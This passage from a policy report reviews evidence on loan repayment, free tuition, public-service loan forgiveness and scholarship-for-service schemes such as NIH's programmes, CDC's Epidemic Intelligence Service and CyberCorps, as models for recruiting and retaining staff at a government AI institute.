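### Loan repayment in government laboratories

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has been repaying researchers' loans since 1989, starting with scientists in its own laboratories. This is the closest medical parallel to an AI institute's situation, because these scientists are government employees and universities and companies generally offer better pay, sometimes with bonuses and stock options.

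Glazerman, Silva and Seftor (2005), in *The NIH Intramural Research Loan Repayment Program*, brought together two evaluations of the scheme. At the time, the main awards paid up to $35,000 a year to researchers who committed to two or three years. To qualify, researchers had to have debts of at least 20% of their starting salary. Most owed far more. Of the recipients who answered a survey, 86% had arrived with debts above $50,000, and 61% had started on a salary below $50,000.

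The evaluators measured recruitment by surveying the directors of NIH's fellowship programmes for doctors. Among 141 candidates, those who seemed eligible for loan repayment accepted 84% of job offers, compared with 67% for those who seemed ineligible. Differences in how attractive the fellowships were could explain the gap, but it was about the same (19 points) in the six programmes that made offers to both groups. Those six programmes had only 35 candidates in total, and the directors were guessing who was eligible.

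A second survey gives reason to doubt that the effect was so large across the whole scheme. Of the researchers who received loan repayment, 53% had not heard of it when they started work at NIH, so it cannot have influenced their decision to come. Even those who knew about it usually had to accept the job before finding out whether they would get an award. Awareness improved over time, and 15 of 19 recipients in discussion groups in 2003 had learned of the scheme while NIH was recruiting them. For several it was a major reason to come, and for others it was a smaller factor that settled a close decision.

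NIH could have recruited more people for the same money by putting the award in the job offer. Someone comparing two salaries will give little weight to a payment that a committee might not approve next year.

The evaluators measured retention by comparing about 400 recipients with more than 600 researchers who had joined the same institutes in the same years with the same job titles. The table shows the share of each group still at NIH and the share still in any kind of research.

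| Years since joining | Recipients still at NIH | Others still at NIH | Recipients still in research | Others still in research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 87% | 99% | 93% |
| 3 | 86% | 69% | 93% | 86% |
| 5 | 53% | 39% | 80% | 77% |
| 10 | 34% | 15% | 74% | 52% |

The retention gap at NIH opens in the second and third years, when most recipients are still under contract. An obligation to stay should produce this pattern, but so would selection, because people who planned to leave within a year had no reason to sign, and those who left before hearing of the scheme count as non-recipients. The gap was still there after five years, when most contracts had ended, and adjusting for age, degree and other characteristics widened it from 14 points to 23.

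The effect on research as a whole looks much smaller. After five years the two groups differed by only three points, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Many of the researchers who left NIH without an award evidently continued research elsewhere. Loan repayment may have helped NIH more than it helped medical research, which is fine if the aim is to staff a particular laboratory. The difference reappears at ten years, but that row covers only about 200 people, all from the scheme's early days.

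Over the first five years, the yearly gaps at NIH add up to about seven extra months of work per recipient, or nine after the adjustments. If the scheme caused all nine and a recipient drew the maximum for two years, NIH paid $70,000 for nine months of additional work, or roughly $90,000 per extra year, on top of salary. If selection explains half of the gap, the cost per extra year doubles.

Glazerman and colleagues also predicted that recipients would spend 12 years at NIH on average, compared with seven for everyone else. They extrapolated from people who joined in the early 1990s, when it may have been easier to stay. But most recipients in the discussion groups saw little chance of staying more than a year or two beyond their contracts, because their fellowships were temporary and permanent posts were scarce, problems that loan repayment does not solve.

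### Loan repayment for university researchers

NIH also runs a much larger programme for researchers at universities, hospitals and other non-profit or government institutions. It offers them up to $100,000 in loan repayment for two years of research (NIH, 2026). They must spend at least 20 hours a week on it, so a doctor can treat patients for the rest of the week and lose less income than a full-time researcher would.

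Under its formula for applicants, NIH repays a quarter of a person's eligible debt for each year of the contract, up to $50,000 a year. A first award of two years therefore clears at most half of the debt. A researcher who owes $80,000 gets $40,000, and only those who owe $200,000 or more get the full $100,000.

In the 2026 round NIH made 1,434 awards worth $99.7 million, an average of about $69,500. It funded 83% of the 1,730 applications it received. Between 2012 and 2021, according to NIH, it received about 2,600 applications a year and funded 51% of them. The number of awards has hardly changed, so the funding rate rose mainly because fewer people applied. The drop in applications is surprising, given that the maximum award rose from $35,000 to $50,000 a year in the meantime.

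According to *Physician-scientists in the United States at 2020*, the programme has "undoubtedly made an important contribution" to the number of doctors who do research. It has paid off the debts of several thousand doctors, but the number of awards does not show how many of them would have left research without it.

*Impact of the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's Loan Repayment Program* (Kalantari, Tigno and colleagues, 2021) is a better attempt. It followed all 2003 and 2008 applicants to this NIH institute's program for ten years to see whether they later sought NIH grants to run their own research projects. Among the 2003 applicants, 64% of those who received loan repayment did so, compared with 37% of those who were turned down. For the 2008 applicants, the figures were 67% and 31%.

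These differences are large, but reviewers had chosen the winners partly for their potential to pursue a research career and their ability to obtain funding, so they would probably have done better even without loan repayment. They also started from a stronger position, as 22% of the successful applicants in 2008 already had one of NIH's career development grants, which support early-career researchers, compared with 7% of the unsuccessful ones.

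Kalantari and colleagues tried to address this by looking separately at the 133 applicants from 2008 who had never had any NIH support. The winners were still nearly three times as likely to obtain a project grant. The difference for career development grants was no longer statistically significant, but that could easily be because this group included only 37 winners. The adjustment also doesn't account for anything the reviewers saw in the applications, such as a better project or a stronger laboratory.

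The study's count of publications is weaker evidence. About two-thirds of the winners published at least one paper in the period, compared with under a third of the rest. But the researchers could count only papers linked to NIH grants, so people who won more grants had more papers eligible to be counted. A rejected applicant who spent the decade publishing research for a drug company would appear to have left the field.

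Comparing applicants just above and just below the funding line would be fairer, as it would be for the National Health Service Corps. An NIH working group used a version of this method, comparing only applicants within a "bubble" of similar scores. Kalantari and colleagues decided against it because a single institute would have had too few applicants in the bubble. They therefore cannot separate the effect of the money from the reviewers' judgement, and they say that they cannot determine causality.

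The method would still work today, but it would measure the effect of loan repayment on a different group. NIH now rejects only one applicant in six, so applicants near the cutoff are among the weakest. They might be unusually likely to give up research without help, or unlikely to succeed in it even with help.

### The Epidemic Intelligence Service

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, recruits many of its outbreak investigators through a job that comes without a scholarship. Its Epidemic Intelligence Service has hired a class of officers nearly every year since 1951. These doctors, nurses, vets and scientists with doctorates spend two years learning epidemiology on the job. Some work at the CDC's Atlanta headquarters and others in health departments around the country, and any of them may be sent to investigate an outbreak.

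In terms of the signing rule, the fellowship has no award and no buyout price. An officer who leaves after a year loses the second year of training and little else. People are attracted by m, the value they put on the work and on what it does for their careers. Several former CDC directors began as officers, according to The Japan Times, and the fellowship is highly selective. The agency pays for work as the officer does it, so it takes none of the risk that a sponsor takes with a first-year student.

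Prestige may not have been enough for doctors with large debts. Infection Control Today's *Reauthorization of PAHPA Builds Foundation for Public Health Readiness* (2019) reported that a 2019 law provided for repaying the medical school loans of people who serve as officers. Combining prestige with loan repayment makes sense because a candidate who already finds the job attractive needs less money to accept it.

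CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2025 Annual Update* (2026) reports 4,175 alumni, or about 56 for each year of the programme. That total does not show how many stayed in public health, and a handful of famous directors is too small a sample to tell. Even a high retention rate could mean that CDC selected people who would have stayed in the field anyway. Comparing alumni with applicants whom CDC narrowly rejected would be the obvious way to find out what the two years add.

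The programme nearly disappeared in February 2025, when the government was dismissing probationary workers, who have fewer protections than permanent staff. The class of 2024 learned that termination emails would arrive the same afternoon, and the class of 2023 learned that its status was under review. About 30 of the programme's roughly 140 officers were safe for the time being because they had joined through the US Public Health Service, under different rules. Within days the rest were apparently safe too, according to CBS News' *CDC's "disease detectives" apparently spared in DOGE cuts at health agencies*.

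A federal hiring freeze then threatened the next class. Missing one intake of a two-year programme removes half of its officers. The health department granted an exemption, according to CBS News' *CDC disease detectives exempted from Trump hiring freeze, averting cut to program*. Officers were again among the staff who received dismissal notices during the government shutdown that autumn, according to Newsday.

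The service survived, but in February 2026 it had 95 officers in two classes, about a third fewer than a year earlier. According to the CDC, it took applications that spring for a class of 2027.

Short terms and yearly intakes make a fellowship cheap to run and easy to join, but also easy to cut, because a government can shrink it by not hiring. The officers had no scholarship debt when the notices came.

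### Free tuition at New York University

In 2018, New York University (NYU) made tuition free for all its medical students without requiring anything in return, partly in the hope that graduates with less debt would feel free to choose lower-paid fields.

One weakness in that reasoning is that graduates keep the benefit whichever specialty they enter, so free tuition does not change the pay gap between infectious disease and gastroenterology. It can change the choice of someone who hates being in debt or could not manage the repayments on a lower salary, but a student who simply compares lifetime earnings has no new reason to pick the lower-paid field. A lottery among law students provides a better test of whether dislike of debt is strong enough to matter.

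At first sight, free tuition seems to have worked at NYU's smaller medical school on Long Island. *Operationalizing a 3-year standalone, accelerated medical school curriculum* reports that 34 of the 45 graduates in the classes of 2022 and 2023 went into primary care, which is relatively badly paid. The school uses a generous definition of primary care that includes general surgery. Without the surgeons, the share was 67%, more than double the national average of 30%.

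But the school exists to train primary care doctors. It chooses students who want that career, gives them clinical work from the start and graduates them in three years instead of the usual four. Any of these could explain the result, and free tuition might have contributed nothing. The share in primary care also fell from 90% in the first class to 64% in the second, although neither class paid tuition. The classes had only 20 and 25 students, so the decisions of six or seven people account for that drop.

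NYU's main medical school would make a better test because it has no special focus on primary care. Researchers could compare its graduates' specialties before and after tuition became free with those of graduates from similar schools that still charged tuition. They would have to account for the larger applicant pool that free tuition attracts, which lets the school be more selective. Students with the best records are also the most likely to win places in competitive, well-paid specialties, so admitting more of them could hide a real effect of lower debt on everyone else.

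Even if free tuition moves some graduates into lower-paid fields, it is an expensive way to do it. Suppose a school gives $200,000 each to 100 students. Thirty of them would have entered lower-paid fields anyway, and five more do so because of the gift. The school has spent $20 million, or $4 million for each person whose decision changed. If it had paid only the 35 who entered those fields, it would have spent $7 million, or $1.4 million for each changed decision. Restricting the money this way would probably have persuaded more than five, since students who chose gastroenterology would have had to give up the $200,000.

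## Debt relief for people who take any public-service job

Unlike free medical tuition, which benefits graduates whatever work they choose, loan forgiveness benefits only people who spend long enough in qualifying work. They can still choose their job and leave whenever they like. The largest American scheme, Public Service Loan Forgiveness, is already open to anyone with federal student loans who works full-time for the government, including CAISI staff.

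### How the 120 payments work

Congress created the Public Service Loan Forgiveness programme in 2007. The government cancels the rest of a borrower's federal student debt after they have made 120 qualifying monthly payments (ten years' worth) while working full-time for a public body or a charitable non-profit. Nearly a quarter of the college-educated workforce works for an employer that could qualify, according to Reber and Turner (2026), *The past, present, and future of the Public Service Loan Forgiveness program*.

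The benefit depends on how much the borrower pays each month. Under a standard ten-year plan, the 120th payment clears the debt, which leaves nothing to forgive. Borrowers gain only if they have used a plan that bases payments on income. Reber and Turner compare two people who each owe $20,000. One starts on $40,000 a year, gets raises that only match inflation, and has $7,445 forgiven. The other starts on $33,000 but gets much larger raises, and has $10,901 forgiven despite earning more over a lifetime. Doctors can gain far more, because they have large debts and spend years on a trainee's salary before their pay jumps.

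An AI engineer in government would often gain nothing from loan forgiveness. The repayment plan for people who borrow from July 2026 onward charges 10% of income to anyone earning over $100,000. Suppose an engineer at CAISI earns $150,000 and owes $100,000 at 7% interest. She pays $1,250 a month and clears the debt in about nine years, a year before she would qualify for forgiveness. She would benefit only if she owed much more or had already spent several years in a low-paid qualifying job, such as a university research post.

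The programme also does little to help CAISSI compete with universities and non-profit testing groups, because many of their employees qualify on the same terms.

### Who has received relief

By January 2026 the programme had cancelled $90.6 billion of debt for 1.2 million people, an average of nearly $75,000 each. School staff were the largest group, at about 30% of recipients, and health care and government workers made up about 16% each. Among some 19,000 people who had received relief by October 2021, 83% had debt from graduate school and more than 30% earned over $100,000, though this early group may not be typical.

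The programme barely worked for most of its history. Only 96 people received forgiveness in 2017, the first year anyone could, and the government rejected more than 95% of applications. Many borrowers had the wrong kind of federal loan or the wrong repayment plan, and applicants had to sign the forms in ink and send them by post or fax.

In October 2021 the Biden administration announced a temporary waiver that gave borrowers credit for many payments that had not previously counted. About 60% of all recipients received their relief through it. Some had presumably chosen their jobs years earlier because they expected forgiveness. For the others, the waiver came after they had done the work, so it could not have influenced their decision to do it.

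### New limits on borrowing and a failed rule on employers

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 hardly mentions the programme but will make it less generous. It ended loans that let graduate students borrow their full costs with no overall limit. A medical student who would have borrowed $300,000 from the government can now borrow only $200,000. Reber and Turner cite estimates that a quarter to a third of graduate borrowers had been exceeding the new limits. Students can make up the difference with private loans, but the programme does not forgive those.

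The Trump administration also tried to narrow the list of eligible employers. Its rule would have let the education secretary exclude organisations with a "substantial illegal purpose", which included supporting terrorism, helping people break immigration law and giving children certain gender-related treatments. A federal judge in Massachusetts struck the rule down on 30 June 2026, the day before it was due to take effect (Binkley, 2026, *Judge strikes down Trump administration overhaul of student loan forgiveness program*). A second judge ruled against it the same day (Associated Press, 2026, *Judges strike down Trump administration's overhaul of student loan forgiveness program*).

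The administration dropped its appeals against both rulings in October, according to Newhouse (2026) in *The legal fight over the public service student loan forgiveness overhaul*. It gave no explanation (Picchi, *Public Service Loan Forgiveness overhaul dropped by Trump administration*).

The Education Department had expected to exclude fewer than ten employers a year, so the direct effect would have been small, but borrowers could not know which ones would be excluded. Someone eight years into the programme whose employer lost its status would have had to find another eligible job or give up on forgiveness.

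Delays are a more common problem. A lawsuit over one of the income-based repayment plans left many borrowers unable to make qualifying payments from the summer of 2024. The government lets them "buy back" those months, but only if doing so would bring their total to 120 qualifying payments. At the end of 2025 it had 83,370 buyback applications waiting and had been processing fewer than 2,000 a month. At that rate, clearing the queue would take more than three years. In November 2026 the For Purpose Law Group's *New PSLF Program Lawsuit* (2026) reported a new legal challenge over how the department runs the programme.

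### Dismissed before the last payment

In February 2025 the government dismissed Daniel Leckie, a specialist in historic buildings at the General Services Administration, which manages federal property. He was months away from having $80,000 of debt forgiven, according to the ABA Journal's *'I was so close'*. He had spent years in public service, including five at California's transport agency, but changing employers in 2024 had put him back on probation, which he was days from completing.

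A dismissed worker keeps credit for past payments and can add to it in any eligible job with a state, city or charity. That makes loan forgiveness safer for the worker than a contract tied to a single agency. But someone who needs a salary quickly may have to take a private-sector job, as Leckie thought he might, and then gets nothing for the earlier years unless they return to eligible work. If a scheme had been paying off his $80,000 debt in ten equal yearly instalments, he would have received $72,000 by the end of year nine.

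Nobody knows how many of the dismissed workers were in this position. About 19,300 federal employees had filed the form that certifies their employment for the programme, but most of them presumably kept their jobs, and others may have been counting on forgiveness without filing the form.

Leckie said that forgiveness was not why he entered public service, but was part of the reason he stayed so long. One person's account is weak evidence, but it is plausible that forgiveness does more to retain people than to recruit them. A 25-year-old choosing a first job must wait ten years for forgiveness, while a 34-year-old with nine years of payments must wait only one.

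### Does the programme change where people work?

Reber and Turner found little direct evidence either way. The programme is hard to study because it applies to so many employers at once, which leaves no obvious comparison group, and because hardly anyone received forgiveness until recently. Ryan, in *Paying for Law School*, surveyed law students about their debts, career plans and whether they planned to use the programme, but intentions can change a lot over ten years. The American Accounting Association's *Study* (2024) announced research that found the programme had made non-profits more efficient. Better hiring could explain that, but the finding is about organisations, not individual workers' choices.

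The arithmetic suggests that any effect on retention should be concentrated near the end. Let F be the debt that the government will forgive. Leaving out interest and monthly payments, a worker gains by staying until forgiveness when

F > years left × (g − m),

where g is again the pay gap and m the value the worker puts on the job. If F is $75,000 and g − m is $25,000 a year, forgiveness holds the worker only during the last three years. If g − m is $100,000, as it might be for an engineer with an offer from an AI company, it holds them for the last nine months. Once the debt is gone, it gives them no reason to stay at all.

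This can be tested with a smaller federal scheme that cancels $5,000 of teachers' debt, or $17,500 for some teachers of mathematics, science and special education, after five consecutive years in a school with many poor pupils. Walker (2025) compared teachers in Texas according to whether their loans and schools qualified. The scheme raised retention during the first five years, then increased departures from the state's public schools by 1.7 percentage points once teachers had qualified for cancellation. The increase was larger among teachers with high debts. Some teachers seem to have stayed until they qualified and then left. Even so, schools benefit from keeping a teacher for an extra year or two.

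Other research on the same scheme, reported by Reber and Turner, found that neither being eligible nor being told about the scheme affected teachers' employment. The researchers tested the effect of eligibility using a cutoff in the rules, and the effect of information using a randomized trial. They suspected that complicated rules and paperwork explained the lack of effect. Among teachers who had finished their degrees in 2008, only two-thirds had heard of the scheme ten years later and fewer than a fifth had taken part, according to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. About 32,000 teachers received forgiveness in 2020, according to Chalkbeat's *Teacher loan forgiveness, one national strategy for solving educator shortages, isn't working*.

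The two results may be compatible. If few teachers in an eligible school take part, even a real effect on those few would be hard to detect in the average for everyone. But an employer trying to fill vacancies cares about that average.

### A lottery at New York University's law school

A scheme's form can matter as much as its size. New York University's law school tested this by using a lottery to assign admitted students to one of two aid packages, as Field (2009) described in *Educational debt burden and career choice*. Under one, the student borrowed the tuition money and the school repaid the loan if the graduate worked in public interest law, which includes jobs such as representing poor clients. Under the other, the school paid the tuition at the start, and a graduate who did not go into public interest law had to reimburse it.

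The packages had the same monetary value. If each covered $60,000, then under either one a graduate who went into legal aid would end up paying nothing, and a graduate who joined a corporate firm would have to repay $60,000. The main difference was that students were in debt during law school under one package but not under the other.

Students with the tuition package were 36% to 45% more likely to start their careers in public interest law than students with loans. For example, if 20 of every 100 students with loans had done so, 27 to 29 of every 100 with the tuition package would have. When the school announced the lottery results before students had decided whether to enrol, those offered the tuition package were also twice as likely to accept their places.

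That second effect makes the first harder to interpret. The lottery created two similar groups of admitted students, but if many more of one group enrolled, the two groups of enrolled students may have differed. The tuition package could have attracted people who already wanted to do public interest work. This could not happen in years when students learned the lottery result only after enrolling, so those years are a better test of whether the package changed anyone's career.

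Field's explanation is debt aversion, meaning that people dislike owing money over and above the cost of repaying it. This would push graduates with loans toward corporate jobs, where higher salaries let them repay sooner, and push graduates whose tuition the school has paid away from those jobs, since they would owe money only if they took one. Students may also have doubted that the school would keep repaying their loans for years, which would make the loan package worth less to them even without debt aversion.

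*Constrained After College*, by Rothstein and Rouse, found a similar pattern among undergraduates. In the early 2000s, a highly selective university replaced the loans in its financial aid with grants. From this change, the researchers estimated that debt led graduates to take jobs with substantially higher salaries and made them less likely to take low-paid public interest jobs. But the grants also made students richer than loans would have, and left them with no monthly payments to make on a first salary, so the law school's lottery, which kept the value of the aid the same, is better evidence for debt aversion.

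However, the evidence comes from one elite law school. Its graduates could earn far more at corporate firms than in public interest law, which makes them a better guide to AI engineers than most students. They also faced large tuition bills, so the effect should be smaller in a field whose graduates have little debt. The results cover only first jobs, so they cannot show whether the extra public interest lawyers were still in that field five years later.

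This finding is useful to a government that already plans to pay for students' education. Paying their tuition and asking those who leave public service to reimburse it should attract more people than lending them the money and promising to repay the loan later, and it need not cost more per student.

### Florida's payments to teachers

From the mid-1980s to 2010, Florida helped repay the student loans of teachers in shortage subjects. It paid up to $2,500 a year for four years towards undergraduate loans, or up to $5,000 a year for two years towards graduate loans. Teachers therefore did not have to wait long to benefit, according to *If we forgive your student loans, will you please come teach?*, a Brookings article by Li Feng, one of the economists who evaluated the scheme.

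The state board of education revised the list of shortage subjects every year. Feng and Sass (2018), in *The Impact of Incentives to Recruit and Retain Teachers in "Hard-to-Staff" Subjects*, used those revisions to estimate the effect on teacher departures. If chemistry joined the list and history did not, they could compare the change in departures among chemistry teachers with the change among history teachers. This removes any fixed difference between the two groups, along with anything that affected all teachers equally, such as a recession. The estimate would be biased if something else changed for chemistry teachers at the same time. For instance, if a subject joined the list because many teachers had just left, departures might have fallen somewhat anyway.

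In the 2000–2001 school year, Florida also paid a one-time bonus of up to $1,200 to shortage-subject teachers with satisfactory performance ratings. The table shows the main results, including figures Bidwell reported in *Study*, an article for financial aid administrators. The reductions are relative, so a 10% reduction would lower a 20% chance of leaving to 18%.

| Teachers | Payment | Reduction in the chance of leaving |
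|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Loan payments | 10.4% |
| Science | Loan payments | 8.9% |
| Special education, before the 2002 funding cut | Loan payments, usually $2,000–$3,000 a year | 10.1%–12.3% |
| Special education, after the cut | Loan payments, about half as large | 0.5% |
| All shortage subjects | One-time bonus of up to $1,200 | 32.2% |

According to Chalkbeat's *A simple solution for solving teacher shortages* (2017), about 17% of teachers would normally quit after their first year. Eligibility for loan payments lowered that to about 15.3%, and the bonus lowered it to roughly 11%.

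At $1,200 each, bonuses for those 100 teachers would cost $120,000, or $20,000 for each departure prevented. Each prevented departure also saves the cost of recruiting and training a replacement, and Feng and Sass judged both the bonus and the loan payments to be worth their cost. However, the bonus may only have delayed departures by a year, and the study did not cover what happened after the payments ended.

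The bonus probably did better partly because it also reached teachers without student debt. Feng and Sass found that the bonus had a larger effect than loan payments of similar size, which suggests that teachers value cash more than an equivalent reduction in debt. But Florida paid the bonus in only one year, so something unusual about that year could explain part of the difference.

When Florida roughly halved the payments in 2002, their effect on special education teachers almost disappeared. Small payments may go unnoticed, or may be too little to make up for a difficult job. The cut could also have made teachers doubt that the remaining payments would continue. Feng concludes that a state with a limited budget should pay a few teachers well instead of paying many teachers a little.

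Mathematics and science teachers responded even though many could earn more elsewhere. The payments were fairly large compared with what they would gain by leaving. If a science teacher could earn $15,000 a year more in industry, a payment of $2,500 would cover a sixth of the pay gap. For the experienced CAISSI engineer with a pay gap of $305,000, a sixth would be about $51,000 a year, or five times the maximum that a federal agency can pay towards an employee's student loans.

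### What delay and doubt cost

Florida's one-time bonus had a clear effect within a year. The federal award to teachers was much larger but required a five-year wait, and it had little or no effect. The schemes differed in other ways too, but a simple calculation shows why the wait could matter so much.

Suppose a graduate values money 10% less for each year she has to wait for it, and thinks there is a 10% chance each year that the scheme will end or she will lose her job. The scheme could give her a $75,000 award in several ways.

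| When the state pays | Value to the graduate | Expected cost to the state | Value per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the start | $75,000 | $75,000 | $1.00 |
| $7,500 at the end of each year for ten years | $28,000 | $44,000 | $0.64 |
| All after ten years | $9,000 | $26,000 | $0.35 |

The late award seems to cost the government little because most people in her position never collect it. But each dollar the government does spend is only about a third as strong an incentive as a dollar paid at the start. This estimate depends on the two 10% assumptions, and the difference would be smaller for someone more patient or more trusting. After the dismissals of 2025, though, a 10% yearly risk may not seem excessive to a new federal employee.

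A graduate who is paid everything at the start could take the money and leave. The law school's tuition package therefore required anyone who did not do the work to repay the money. A government agency could do the same, but it would also need to waive repayment for anyone it dismissed through no fault of their own. Otherwise someone in Leckie's position would lose their salary and also have to repay the money.

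## CyberCorps, the US scholarship for government cybersecurity and AI work

The US program CyberCorps: Scholarship for Service pays students' tuition upfront and requires them to repay it if they do not go into public service. It trains people for cybersecurity jobs, mostly in federal agencies, and expanded in 2026 to cover AI. It is the closest existing model for a scheme to staff an AI institute, because its graduates are technical and companies compete for them. For more than twenty years, nearly all of them found government work. Then federal agencies froze hiring in 2025, and hundreds of graduates who could not find government jobs risked having to repay their scholarships.

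### How the contract works

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research and science education, runs the programme with OPM and the Department of Homeland Security. NSF gives grants to universities, which choose the students. According to NSF's report to Congress, *CyberCorps® Scholarship For Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026), 106 institutions had active grants in January 2026. The budget for the grants was about $72 million in fiscal year 2025.

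Scholars receive tuition, a stipend and a professional development allowance for up to three years while they study full-time for a cybersecurity-focused degree. They must be US citizens or permanent residents, though only citizens can hold a security clearance. They must also spend ten weeks as full-time interns at a government agency, according to slides from OPM's *Advisory Board Meeting* (2026). The internship lets the scholar and the agency assess each other, and the agency can start the scholar's clearance process early.

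After graduating, scholars must work in government for as long as the scholarship lasted. OPM must approve the job, which has to involve cybersecurity. Scholars have 18 months to start and five years to finish. Work for an ordinary government contractor does not count.

Anyone who fails to meet these terms must repay the money. Any unpaid amount becomes a federal student loan, with interest charged from the date of the award. NSF can extend the deadline for further study, family leave, military duty or other exceptional circumstances. It rarely cancels an obligation, and does so only for death, permanent disability or extreme hardship. Between 2018 and 2025 it fully released seven students and partly released eleven.

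The buyout price, K in the first section, is therefore roughly the award plus interest, whereas the National Health Service Corps charges its scholars three times the award. Suppose a student receives $150,000 over three years and then starts a government job at $85,000. Ignoring interest, she gains by repaying instead of serving only if three years of service would cost her more than $150,000, or $50,000 a year.

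If a bank offers her $115,000, the pay gap is $30,000 a year and she has good reason to serve. If an AI company offers her $300,000, about the lowest salary before equity in Anthropic's 2025 advertisements for research engineers, the gap is $215,000. She would repay the money and leave unless she valued the government job at more than $165,000 a year beyond its salary. Even with the Corps' triple charge, she would stay only if that value exceeded $65,000. The CyberCorps contract is strong enough to keep graduates with ordinary cybersecurity offers, but not those whom leading AI companies want.

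### Hiring without a competition

Federal law lets agencies appoint CyberCorps graduates without running a competition. Graduates start in the "excepted service", the part of the federal workforce outside the normal appointment rules, and an agency can later move them into permanent jobs, also without a competition. This removes one of the slower steps in federal hiring, though not the security clearance. But the law doesn't require agencies to hire these graduates, and the scholarship doesn't guarantee them a job.

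The programme also restricts where scholars can work. At least 70% are supposed to join federal executive agencies. Up to 20% can go to Congress, state, local and tribal governments, or federally funded research centres, and up to 10% can teach at participating universities.

Totals from NSF's list of employers show that about 63% of the 4,724 graduates placed since 2001 went to executive agencies and 37% to the second group, which includes national laboratories such as Sandia. Only 16 became teachers. Because these totals cover the programme's whole life, recent classes may have met the target. But research centres and state governments have clearly hired many graduates, and a strict 70% rule makes it harder for scholars to take jobs there when federal agencies stop hiring.

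The largest single employer is the National Security Agency, with 846 graduates, or 18% of the total. The War Department, which includes that agency, took 42%. Intelligence agencies can offer work that no company can legally do, such as breaking into foreign networks, so some graduates probably accept lower pay for it. An AI institute with access to unreleased models has a similar attraction.

The 1,387 people in NSF's salary table, who graduated between 2020 and 2025, earned an average of $84,587. That is almost exactly the £65,000 minimum of UK AISI's technical pay range, at $1.30 to the pound. The 42 people with doctorates averaged $115,056. The lowest salary in the table, $15,782, is too low for a full-time professional job, so a few entries are probably part-time work or mistakes.

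Few scholars are research scientists. On average, about 55% of those who graduated between 2018 and 2025 earned master's degrees, 40% bachelor's degrees and 3.5% doctorates. With about 350 graduates a year, that would give the whole of government about a dozen people with doctorates each year.

### How many found government work

By October 2025, 6,146 students had enrolled and 5,341 had graduated. NSF reports a placement rate of 95.3%, which an appendix shows is based on 4,724 out of 4,959 graduates having found approved jobs. The 4,959 excludes 410 graduates who were still looking for work and had not reached their deadline.

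Leaving out graduates who are still looking for work is reasonable in a normal year, when most of them would soon find jobs. Among graduates who started work between 2015 and October 2025, 81% did so within six months. But the omission is misleading when hiring stops, because graduates can spend 18 months looking before they count against the placement rate. The table shows the effect of including them, along with the 156 students who left the programme without graduating.

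| People counted | Number | Share placed |
|---|---|---|
| NSF's denominator | 4,959 | 95.3% |
| Plus graduates still looking | 5,369 | 88.0% |
| Plus people who left without graduating | 5,525 | 85.5% |

The second row is 28 higher than the number of graduates in NSF's main text, which makes little difference. NSF's year-by-year figures are less reliable. The yearly placements add up to only 4,056, and NSF lists 462 of the 463 students who enrolled in 2023 as still at university two years later. Some of the recent figures are probably out of date, so the totals are safer to use.

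OPM gives a placement rate of 92% for August 2025 without defining it. On any of these measures, CyberCorps did better than the medical schemes that Bärnighausen and Bloom reviewed, where an average of 71% of participants served. The comparison is loose, because graduates count as placed once they start a job, even if they don't finish their service. Still, with a rate this high and a penalty this mild, most scholars probably either wanted the work or had no offer good enough to make them leave.

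The first classes did worse. Of the 112 graduates who had enrolled in 2002, the government released 16 from their obligations, and it released 16 of the 214 who had enrolled in 2003. Those two classes account for half of all the graduates it has ever released, so there is a precedent for releasing a sizeable share of a class.

### How long they stay

Until 2025, CyberCorps had no system for recording how long every graduate stayed in a job. It relied on surveys, which OPM began in 2015 after the Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended better monitoring. Two of those surveys asked graduates how long they had spent in their first position after university. One covered people who had completed their service within the past year, and the other covered those who had completed it one to eight years earlier.

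| Time in first position | Completed service in the past year | Completed service 1–8 years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 10% | 6% |
| 1–2 years | 28% | 20% |
| 2–3 years | 40% | 22% |
| 3–4 years | 18% | 20% |
| 4–5 years | 4% | 17% |
| Over 5 years | 1% | 15% |

The first column corrects misprints in the NSF report, which gives 38% for four to five years and 5% for five to six. Those groups contain seven people and one person, out of 184. The report also gives the total as 187 instead of 184.

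These figures measure time in a position, not with an employer. A promotion within the same career ladder doesn't count as a move, but a transfer to a different job in the same agency does. Of the people who had just completed their service, 19 had spent less than a year in their first position. Scholarships last one to three years, so most of those 19 must have finished their service in another approved job.

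The first column is also weak evidence about retention after the obligation, because these people had only just become free to leave. Someone who had finished a two-year obligation six months earlier could have been in the job for two and a half years at most.

The second column is more useful. About 52% of that group had stayed in their first position for at least three years, which is as long as the longest scholarship. Retention with the same employer must have been higher, since some of the others moved to new jobs inside their agencies. But only 440 people answered, out of probably around 2,000 who were eligible, judging by class sizes, and those who had left government may have been less likely to reply. Neither survey shows what share of graduates were still in public service after five years.

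### Whether the scholarship made a difference

In an evaluation that OPM completed in 2025, 72% of supervisors rated CyberCorps graduates as better employees than others in similar positions, and 70% rated CyberCorps interns above other interns. The evaluators collected opinions and did not compare the two groups' work. Universities select scholars competitively, so the scholars may well have been stronger students before they entered the program. Supervisors who had chosen to hire them also had some reason to view their own choices favorably.

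The evidence that the scholarship changes careers comes mostly from interviews. In CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them* (2025), some participants said they had always wanted to work in government, while others had not considered it until they looked for a way to pay for their degrees. The scholarship redirected anyone in the second group who went on to serve, but there are too few interviews to tell how common such people are.

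Researchers could run a better test because universities joined the programme at different times. They could check whether the share of a university's cybersecurity graduates entering government rose after it began to offer the scholarship, compared with universities that had not yet joined. NSF reports no such comparison.

Even if every placement were a gain, the programme is small relative to the field. Henry Young of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told CyberScoop that it was probably working, but not on the scale of the problem. The United States has an estimated 500,000 unfilled cybersecurity jobs, though most are in companies.

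In 2022 the GAO also recommended that NSF adopt a strategy for identifying, reducing and reporting risks to the programme. NSF says it has since done so and now manages risk as part of its normal operations. It does not name the risks it identified, but the most damage came when the single group of employers for which the programme trained people stopped hiring.

### Withdrawn offers and cancelled internships

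The trouble began in February 2025, as the new administration cut the federal workforce. Employers including NASA, the health department and the Defense Contract Management Agency withdrew offers, according to Defense One's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025). Some scholars also lost the managers who had planned to hire them. One student had left a ten-year business career to retrain and had interned at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks.

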